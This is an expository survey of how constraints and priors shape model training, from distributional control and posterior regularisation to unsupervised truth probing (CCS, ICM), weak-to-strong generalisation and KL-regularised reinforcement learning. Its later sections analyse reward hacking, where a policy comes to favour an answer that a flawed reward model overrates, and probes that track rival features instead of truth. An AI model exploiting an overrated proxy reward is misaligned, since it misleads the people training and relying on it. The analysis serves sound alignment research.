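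The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but training may not reach it. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write texts that a classifier would label "very positive", with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty on KL divergence. Of the 10,000 texts they sampled from the trained model, 7,978 were one of two sentences promoting news organisations. The fault lay in the training, not the objective, because when the reward is either 0 or 1, the best policy keeps the original relative probabilities of all successful texts, whatever the value of β. Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it, since a designer can fail at either.

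Khalifa and colleagues' method specifies the target distribution, then trains the policy to match it. It samples texts and reinforces each in proportion to how much more likely it is under the target than under the model that generated it. This produced much more varied texts across 17 tests with required words, topics or tones. Some texts still broke the rule when training stopped, so a designer who needs a guarantee would have to add a filter.

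### Setting an average over many outputs

Some requirements don't apply to any single output. There is nothing wrong with a biography of a man, but Khalifa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. No rule about individual biographies can express a target of 50%. They therefore proposed distributional control, which looks for the distribution p that solves this problem:

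minimise KL(p‖π₀), subject to E_p[φᵢ(y)] = μᵢ for every i

Each φᵢ is a feature of an output, E_p is its average under p, and μᵢ is the target for that average. Here there is one feature, which is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and its target is 0.5. The solution has the form

p(y) = π₀(y) exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y))/Z

where the λᵢ are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that an algorithm adjusts until the averages are right. For the biographies, exp(λ) has to be 0.926/0.074, or 12.5. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and each biography of a man is a little over half as likely.

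A penalty could produce the same distribution if β were 0.4 and each biography of a woman earned a reward of 1, according to the formula for the best policy. With a smaller β, women would be the subject of more than half the biographies. The designer would have to search for the right β, which depends on how often the reference model already writes about women, but can avoid this search by stating the average directly.

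The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of the 50% target. When the researchers required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% were about women. These shortfalls arose in training the policy, since the target distribution meets the constraints almost exactly.

A constraint on an average also leaves many other properties of the output unconstrained. The solution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within each group, so if the reference model writes about women mostly as artists, the corrected model will too. To change this, a designer has to add a constraint for each profession.

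### Constraining guesses about missing labels

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) had earlier used constraints on averages for a different purpose, to guide a model's guesses about missing labels. Its running example is a program that marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with few or no labelled sentences to learn from. A linguist could add the constraint that every sentence should contain at least one verb. This is easy to state about the labels but hard to express as a prior on the model's parameters, such as the probability that a noun follows an adjective.

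Posterior regularisation applies the knowledge to the labels. It chooses the parameters θ to maximise

L(θ) − min KL(q‖p_θ(Y|X)), over all q with E_q[φ(X,Y)] ≤ b

L(θ) measures how well the parameters explain the data, and p_θ(Y|X) gives the model's probabilities for the labels Y of the sentences X. The distributions q are those that satisfy the constraint. For the verb rule, φ is minus the number of verbs in a sentence and b is −1, so the average number of verbs must be at least 1. The penalty is the divergence between p_θ(Y|X) and the nearest q. Training alternates between finding that q and refitting θ to the labels q gives. This can work without labelled examples.

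Suppose the model gives one sentence a 50% probability of having no verbs, 40% of having one and 10% of having two, an average of 0.6. The nearest distribution with an average of 1 gives 26%, 47% and 26%. More than a quarter of the probability still falls on labellings without a verb, because the labellings with two verbs bring the average up to 1. To guarantee a verb, the model would have to keep track of whether one had already occurred. The simple model in the example uses only the previous label, so it can't do this. The trained model may also miss the average on new sentences. Ganchev and colleagues suggest applying the constraint again when labelling them, which improved some of their results.

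Constraints can also contradict one another, so that no q satisfies them all. To handle this, Ganchev and colleagues let q miss its targets and either limit or penalise the total shortfall. The two versions are equivalent in that for every limit, some penalty weight leads to the same parameters. A limit suits a designer who can say how much violation is tolerable, but a penalty is more convenient when nobody knows whether the constraints are compatible, because a solution always exists.

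### Building a shape into the prior

A designer may know the general shape of a relationship but not its formula. Many measurements in chemistry and biology rise from zero and then level off, such as the speed of an enzyme reaction as the concentration of its ingredients increases. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, tested how much it helps to tell a model that a curve never decreases. They used simulated curves so they could compare each estimate with the truth.

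Their main test covered five kinds of curve, with 50 simulated experiments on each. Each experiment had 20 measurements, with random errors of about a tenth of the curve's final height. The model had to estimate the saturation point, which they defined as the input where the curve reaches 95% of its plateau, and give a 95% interval for it. They counted how often the interval contained the true value.

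The model builds each curve from 25 smooth steps that each rise once and never fall. The steps have positive weights, so no combination of them can fall. The prior therefore gives falling curves zero probability, which makes it a hard constraint. It also includes a roughness penalty, a softer preference for weights that change steadily from one step to the next. The model learns the strength of this preference from the measurements.

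The intervals contained the true saturation point in 94% of the experiments. Navabi and Takoudis compared this with a Gaussian process, a standard prior that favours smooth curves but permits dips. Its intervals contained the truth in only 64% of the experiments, and its average curve dipped somewhere in 70% of the fits. They then projected the fitted curves, replacing each with the nearest curve that never decreases. This removed the dips, but coverage was still only 61% because projection keeps the Gaussian process's overconfidence about where the curve lies.

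The gap between the full model's 94% coverage and the unconstrained Gaussian process's 64% probably exaggerates the value of the shape constraint. The Gaussian process treated its fitted settings, such as how quickly curves can vary, as known exactly. This would make its intervals too narrow even without any dips, so Navabi and Takoudis describe the gap as an upper bound on what the constraint contributes. The 94% is also an average, and coverage was only 78% for one kind of curve, which has a sharp corner.

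Requiring the curve never to decrease did little for accuracy. The full model's average error was 0.039, compared with 0.049 for the Gaussian process, but without the roughness penalty its error rose to 0.078, because a curve that never decreases can still follow the noise by rising in jerks. Much of the full model's advantage over the Gaussian process came from the choice of measurements, most of which each model made for itself. When both used the measurements that the full model had chosen, the Gaussian process's error was only 7% higher.

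Fitting the exact formula behind each curve gave an error of 0.038, almost the same as assuming only the shape, while fitting a wrong formula gave up to three times the error. But if the true response rises to a peak and then falls, the model still fits a rising curve, and the user can't tell from the fit that the assumed shape is wrong.

### Expert knowledge when data are few

Experts sometimes know how one input affects the result on average, even when many other inputs also matter. For example, the strength of concrete grows roughly with the logarithm of its age, but also depends on the mix. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) turns this kind of knowledge into a penalty based on partial dependence, which is a model's average prediction when one input is set to a chosen value and the others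 are taken from the data. To compute it for concrete aged 28 days, one sets the age of every sample to 28 days, leaves the mixes unchanged and averages the predictions.

Forcing a neural network to match the expert's curve exactly at every age would be difficult, so Claes and colleagues minimised

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × mismatch with the expert's curve

Both terms are mean squared differences. The expert supplies only the form of the curve, such as a logarithm, and training can estimate its height and steepness. The researchers chose λ from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by testing each on validation data.

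The penalty helped most when data were few. On one simulated problem, networks trained with it on 50 samples predicted about as well as unconstrained networks trained on 300. Each network also used a validation set as large as its training set, so the totals were 100 and 600 labelled samples. This was a favourable case because the expert's formula was correct by construction. On real measurements of concrete, the benefit was clear with 25 samples but had disappeared by 100, when the networks could learn the logarithmic trend from the data.

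The ages at which the researchers applied the penalty also mattered. In another test, they trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old, then had them predict the strength of older samples. Applying the penalty at evenly spaced ages across the full range kept the errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. Applying it only at the ages in the training data gave little or no improvement over ordinary training, and made predictions worse with the smallest training sets. Both methods used the same logarithmic formula, but the second never applied it beyond 15 days, where the networks had no measurements to learn from.

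Like other constraints on averages, this penalty can fail when opposite effects cancel out. If age strengthened one mix and weakened another, a network could match the average curve while being wrong about both.

### Matching the form to the knowledge

Designers can combine these forms, as Navabi and Takoudis did when they banned falling curves but only discouraged rough ones. A sensible default is to use hard rules for what is certain and penalties for what is only likely. The table shows which form suits each common kind of knowledge.

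| What the designer knows | Suitable form | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some outputs are never acceptable, and a check can recognise them | Hard constraint, applied as a filter | No curse words | The filter misses violations or rejects a whole topic |
| A check can estimate how likely an output is to be correct | Soft filter | Weighting answers by a verifier's score | The estimates are overconfident |
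| Some outputs are undesirable but occasionally worth having | Penalty | A small charge for strong language | Violations earn more reward than the penalty removes |
| A certain share of outputs should have some property | Distributional control | Half of all biographies about women | Imbalances within each group remain |
| Missing labels should follow a pattern on average | Posterior regularisation | At least one verb per sentence | Individual cases still break the pattern |
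| A relationship can only go one way | Shape built into the prior | A response that never decreases | The true relationship reverses, and the fit gives no warning |
| One input has a known average effect | Penalty on partial dependence | Concrete strength rising with the logarithm of age | Opposite effects cancel in the average |

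## Constraints that replace missing labels

The penalty on partial dependence supplemented real measurements of concrete, but some designers have no measurements or labels at all. They need a constraint that excludes nearly every wrong answer. Posterior regularisation can sometimes work without labels for simple models of language. Researchers have also tried using constraints in place of labels with neural networks that track moving objects, and with language models on questions that people may be unable to check.

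### Learning from a law of motion

Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a network to report the height of a thrown pillow in each frame of a video, without giving it a single measured height. They relied on the law of free fall:

y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + ½at², with a = −9.8 m/s²

The starting height y₀ and speed v₀ vary from throw to throw, but the acceleration a is constant, so at ten frames a second the change in height between frames must fall by 9.8 cm with each frame. The network produced a number for each of five consecutive frames, and an algorithm found the parabola with the right curvature that was closest to these numbers. The loss was the total distance between the numbers and the parabola.

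The researchers filmed 65 throws. On images held back from training, the network's outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with heights marked by hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on such labels. Correlation ignores any constant offset in the heights. The law doesn't determine that offset, because adding a metre to every height doesn't change the motion.

The law worked well because trivial outputs don't satisfy it. A constant output, for example, has no curvature. The network also processed each frame separately, so it couldn't produce a parabola by counting frames. To satisfy the law, it had to extract something from the image that moves like a falling object.

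A second experiment, on people walking across a scene, lacked this protection. Stewart and Ermon assumed that people walk at constant speed. A network that outputs 5 for every image satisfies this assumption, because zero is a constant speed, and without a safeguard, training always ended in a constant output. They therefore rewarded outputs that varied within a sequence. Because this reward could grow without limit as the outputs got larger, they also penalised outputs outside the range 0 to 10.

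With both terms, the correlation was 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels, which had overfitted to only 11 walks. But the researchers used labels to fit a scale and offset for each walk before measuring the correlation, so the score shows that the network tracked movement within a scene, not that its outputs meant the same thing in different scenes. The loss also doesn't distinguish left from right, because a mirror image of the correct positions satisfies every term.

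The third experiment used a logical rule instead of a law of motion. Stewart and Ermon generated images of video-game characters in which Mario always appears if Peach does, and trained one network to detect each character. The rule required the Mario network to output yes whenever the Peach network did. Both networks could satisfy it by outputting yes for every image, so the loss again included terms that rewarded varied outputs. These terms still allowed a solution that satisfies the rule but in which the Peach network is correct and the Mario network is wrong whenever Peach is absent. To exclude it, Stewart and Ermon based each network's output on one small region of the image, which can show that a character is present but not that the character is absent from the whole image.

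Some laws need fewer extra terms to rule out wrong solutions. *Physics-informed Convolutional Neural Networks for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021) trained a network to predict temperatures from the positions of heat sources, using a physics-based loss and no labels. The network was about as accurate as one trained on 4,000 labelled examples, and more labels improved accuracy only slightly. Once the heat sources and the conditions at the edges are fixed, the heat equation normally has a single solution, so a network that satisfies it has the right answer. For walking, the designers had to discover each wrong solution and write a term to rule it out. Stewart and Ermon call this work a form of supervision, though one that doesn't take more effort as the dataset grows.

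### Contrast-consistent search

Logic supplies a few constraints on which statements can be true, although no equation determines whether a given statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses these constraints to answer yes-no questions from a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain enough information to identify the correct answer. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is designed to recover that information without labels.

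CCS first turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

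L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second pushes one of them close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both terms are necessary. With only the consistency term, a probe could output 0.5 for everything, and with only the confidence term, it could output 0 for everything. These solutions correspond to the constant outputs in the walking experiment.

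The first and last rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". The researchers evaluated both assignments and reported the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also describe a way to find the correct assignment without labels, in principle, by using statements joined by "and".

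The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after a correction that made half the answers positive, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the test datasets. CCS also depended less on the wording of the question. When each question was preceded by a list of wrongly answered ones, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model scored 83.8%, slightly higher than without the list.

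### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns, Ye and colleagues assumed that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't favour truth.

The proof is short. Suppose a probe ignores what a question asks and responds only to its length. For long questions it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and for short ones p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Every pair sums to one and every answer is confident, so the loss is zero. The same construction works for any feature that divides the questions into two groups. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe, choose any set of questions, and replace both probabilities for each of them with one minus their value. The answers to those questions reverse, but the loss stays the same. (This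 requires a small correction to the loss, which as originally written slightly favours low probabilities.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

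The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions did not show this pattern until the text repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only be detecting whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the text, rather than tracking anyone's opinion.

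The prompt in the third experiment described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, then asked for the topic of a new text without stating an opinion on it. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. This failure is more worrying than "Banana" because an auditor who checked only the other topics would miss it. But it did not appear in every model, and simpler methods applied to the same activations mostly gave the correct topic.

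Results from those simpler methods also make it less clear why CCS works. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data varies most, without using logic. Applied to the difference between the activations of each pair, it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. CCS's accuracy may therefore come mostly from the contrast pairs, with the loss adding little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the texts, and that CCS implicitly relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge. The paper proposes another way of normalising the activations.

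Collin Burns offered an answer to this kind of objection in 2022. He accepted that a model might contain several features that behave like truth, but expected them to be few enough that researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how many such features a model contains.

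### Confidence as a supplement to weak labels

A trainer can narrow the choice by providing some labels, even poor ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

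PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but they also copied some of their mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

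L = (1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that an answer is correct, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of f_w and f̂. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original prediction. Without the f̂ term, the target would be 0.3. But the term also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the student had wrongly given the answer 0.2, the target would be 0.075. The researchers therefore started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the weak labels.

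The rounding also contains a prior, because the method sets the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counts as correct, instead of using 0.5. This assumption was sound for the datasets tested, which had been balanced. Choosing the cut-off this way usually made little difference, but it improved the results significantly in a few cases.

The gains were largest when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, with the median PGR across 22 standard language tasks rising from about 25% to nearly 80%. The researchers also used correct labels, which a real trainer in this position wouldn't have, to choose the best time to stop training. Compared with stopping according to the weak labels, this recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence term. The smaller improvement suggests that the term had already prevented much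 of the overfitting to the supervisor's errors, as intended.

The confidence term made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. It also helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models performed worse even with correct labels. On chess puzzles, the best method was to train a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. On predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The most useful step for that task was to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to apply the confidence term to reward models. The balancing step is practical only when there are few possible labels.

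*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found less benefit from the confidence term, which improved GPT-2 models only slightly on a harmlessness dataset. The experiment set the term's weight, α, to 0.2 because a higher weight would have been unstable with its small batches. Its models were also far smaller than GPT-4.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. The large models' training text probably included similar tasks, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. The models were also not trained specifically to imitate small models. But future systems will be trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may make human mistakes much easier for them to copy.

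### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went back to using no labels, but asked for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. It gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

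The first part measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the algorithm shows the model the other examples with their labels and records the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two claims, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, along with the reverse of each. Labeling both original claims true and their reverses false is logically consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. A pretrained model gives the first labeling a higher probability because of how people use the word "harmless". CCS could not distinguish the two labelings, because its loss is the same for both.

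The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from bad early labels. On one benchmark, starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

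Resolving contradictions directly matters because the score penalizes them only lightly. With α at its usual starting value of 50, raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds 50 × log(0.94/0.90), or about 2.2 points. This is more than the penalty for one contradictory pair, even though the formula counts each pair twice. Without the consistency rules, the search can also end up giving every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. This almost always happened on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

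The table compares the accuracy of ICM and CCS with that of models trained on human or gold labels. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the task was to recognise correct solutions.

| Dataset | Supplied labels | Accuracy with supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gold | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Gold | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | One person's choice per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

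ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the first two datasets and did better than ordinary human labels on the third. People do badly at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, with human annotators scoring about 60%. ICM reached 79.7% on this task, compared with 80.5% for gold labels.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether almost any labels of similar accuracy would work as well. They introduced random errors into the correct labels until those labels were no more accurate than ICM's. Models given ICM's labels as examples still performed substantially better. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes aren't random, and the noise corrections for randomly flipped labels would not apply to them.

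In the largest test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with that reward model. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and programming. Another reward model scored the assistants without gold labels, so any bias it shared with the training signal would have gone unnoticed.

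The researchers also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They labeled a poem as better than another if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in a pretrained model connects mentioning the sun with a poem's quality, so the labels the model could easily predict were unrelated to the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and this failure. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over sets of answers and shows that maximising their coherence, the joint probability the model gives them, is a form of regularisation. The paper proves that a model can improve itself this way when its prior approximates the process that produced the data well. A private taste for poems about the sun has almost no weight in the prior, so maximising coherence will not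 recover it.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

In the sun experiment, the model lacked the desired concept. The problem is harder when the model has the right concept but another one is more prominent. Wen and colleagues had hoped that mutual predictability would answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection, since a random feature that satisfies the logical constraints is unlikely to make labels predictable. Mutual predictability should help against a feature such as question length, but less against one such as political leaning, which makes labels very predictable.

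*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods in such cases. Easy-to-hard methods train a model on reliable labels for easy examples in the hope that it will generalize to hard ones. Every method lost accuracy when the data contained a highly salient feature other than truth. The paper suggests that sycophancy distracts these methods from truth more than punctuation or grammatical tense does, because it is more salient to the language model.

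One test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements labeled for both political leaning and factual correctness. When the prompt asked for political leaning, the methods' labels agreed more with leaning than with correctness. When the prompt asked for correctness, the labels still agreed more with leaning for every method except a combination of several PCA probes. A second dataset contained online comments labeled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked for explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that agreed with toxicity about as much as with explicitness, or more.

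These results weaken the case for relying on the prompt to choose the concept. In the harmlessness example, the meaning of a single word was enough to reject the reversed labels, but on LIAR, changing the question from politics to fact had too little effect on most methods. The failure of the easy-to-hard methods also suggests that a small set of trusted labels may not help if the salient feature and the truth agree on most of the easy examples.

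### What consistency can select

Some consistency rules exclude far more than others. A thousand yes-no questions can be answered in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and requiring each statement and its negation to have opposite truth values allows all of them. A rule that links several statements excludes more. For example, four candidate answers to a question can be marked true or false in 16 ways, but only five of those mark at most one answer true. Rules that connect different questions would exclude further combinations. But a coherent set of false beliefs can satisfy any number of logical rules.

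The choice among consistent answers therefore depends on something else, such as weak labels, a pretrained model's probabilities or whichever feature dominates its activations. A trainer who suspects that the model has learned a particular feature instead of truth can test for it with gold labels. Suppose political leaning and factual correctness give the same label on 70% of statements. If the trainer picks ten statements at random to label, there is about a 3% chance that the two agree on all ten. Picking only statements where they disagree is more efficient, because a single reliable label then rules out one of them.

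This works only for rivals that the trainer has thought of, and only if someone can supply the gold label. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues discuss a rival for which meeting both conditions may not be enough, a system that learns to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. It gives the same labels as a system that predicts the truth, except where people are mistaken, and there gold labels from those same people would favour the wrong system.

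## Keeping a model close to a reference model

Wen and colleagues used a pretrained model's probabilities to choose among consistent sets of labels. The same kind of probabilities can help a trainer who has a reward but doesn't fully trust it. The usual method is to penalise the policy for its KL divergence from the reference model. The formula for the best policy under this penalty, used earlier to work out the effect of penalising violations, also shows when the KL penalty limits reward hacking and when it doesn't.

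### Where the formula comes from

The trainer maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and r(y) is the proxy reward for output y. Without the KL term, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it doesn't require a flawed reward. Even a perfect judge of jokes would train a model to tell everyone the same joke. They cite milder cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and programming, where text became less fluent and more repetitive.

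KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, so the penalty amounts to a separate charge on each output. After the charge, an output earns a net reward of

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

An output that has become twice as likely as under the reference model pays 0.69β. Moving probability from an output with a low net reward to one with a high net reward raises J, but it also increases the charge on the output that gains. The best policy is the one at which every output has the same net reward, so no further move helps. Solving for π(y) gives

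π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. If p is the policy in the formula, then for any policy π

J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π‖p)]

KL(π‖p) reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals p, so p is the only policy that maximises J. The identity also holds for models that can't represent p exactly, so maximising J for them means making KL(π‖p) as small as they allow.

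The formula for the best policy is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. If one answer scores d points more than another, its odds relative to the other answer are exp(d/β) times what they were under the reference model. The choice of β therefore sets how much evidence a point of reward provides, much as the noise variance did for the ratings.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues found that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula implies this relationship for small moves away from the reference model, where the gain in reward is about σ√(2KL) and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, but real training moves the model much further.

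### Three answers, one of them a hack

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 6, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C, which is a reward hack. The table shows the formula's results at several values of β.

| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
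|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1.92 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 3.70 | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 5.94 | 0.03 | 4.46 |

A strong penalty improves the policy slightly, because it lets some probability move from A to B while C stays rare. As β falls, C comes to dominate. Its odds against B grow by a factor of exp(4/β), which is 2.7 at β = 4 and 55 at β = 1. The true reward peaks at about 1.41, near β = 3.5, and overoptimisation begins below that value of β.

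At β = 1, the three net rewards all equal 2.15, as the derivation requires. Answer A gets 1 plus a bonus of 1.15 for having become rarer, B gets 2 plus 0.15, and C gets 6 minus 3.85.

The prior in this example is sensible, since it gives the hack only 1%. The problem is the likelihood, under which a proxy reward of 6 is strong evidence that C is good. A better prior can still compensate. If the reference model gave C only 0.1%, C would get about 8% at β = 1 instead of 47%. One way to improve the prior is to use human feedback before the final stage of training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports that including it from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning.

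A trainer can also sample from the best policy without training anything. The reference model generates an answer, and a program keeps it with probability exp((r − 6)/β), where r is the answer's reward and 6 is the highest possible reward. If the program rejects the answer, the model generates another. At β = 1 this takes 47 attempts on average. The accepted answers follow exactly the distribution in the table, including the 47% for C, so the hack comes from the objective and not from the training algorithm.

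### When outputs only pass or fail

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every policy that always passes earns the same reward. The KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the policy that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. If the reference model passes a fraction a of the time, the best policy passes a fraction

m = a exp(1/β)/(1 − a + a exp(1/β))

As β falls towards zero, m approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on passing, which is the same distribution that a filter gives.

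Dymetman uses the same formula to show that the effect of β depends on the reference model. To reach a pass rate of 90%, a trainer needs β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.46 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, no reward is needed.

A pass/fail reward also limits how much the best policy can favour a hack. In the three-answer example, C came to dominate because its proxy reward was higher than that of any honest answer. Under a pass/fail reward, a hack that passes gets the same reward as a correct solution, so the best policy makes no output more than 1/a times as likely as it was under the reference model, where a is the reference model's pass rate. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time, and one in a hundred of those passes is a hack. As β approaches zero, the share of hacks in the best policy's outputs rises only to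 1%.

Real training often misses this optimum. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with a verifier raised the accuracy of single attempts but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, sometimes to below the reference model's level. His explanation starts from a comparison of two policies:

J(π′) − J(π) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from the reference)

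When β is small, almost any gain in pass rate outweighs a large KL divergence. Fine-tuning generally can't make a language model match the conditioned distribution exactly, but the model can easily memorise one passing output. The best policy it can represent at small β may therefore be one that produces the same output every time.

He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first symbol equals the last. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The policy can base the last symbol only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first directly. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the reference model conditioned on passing would give about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained policy put 97% on 000 alone.

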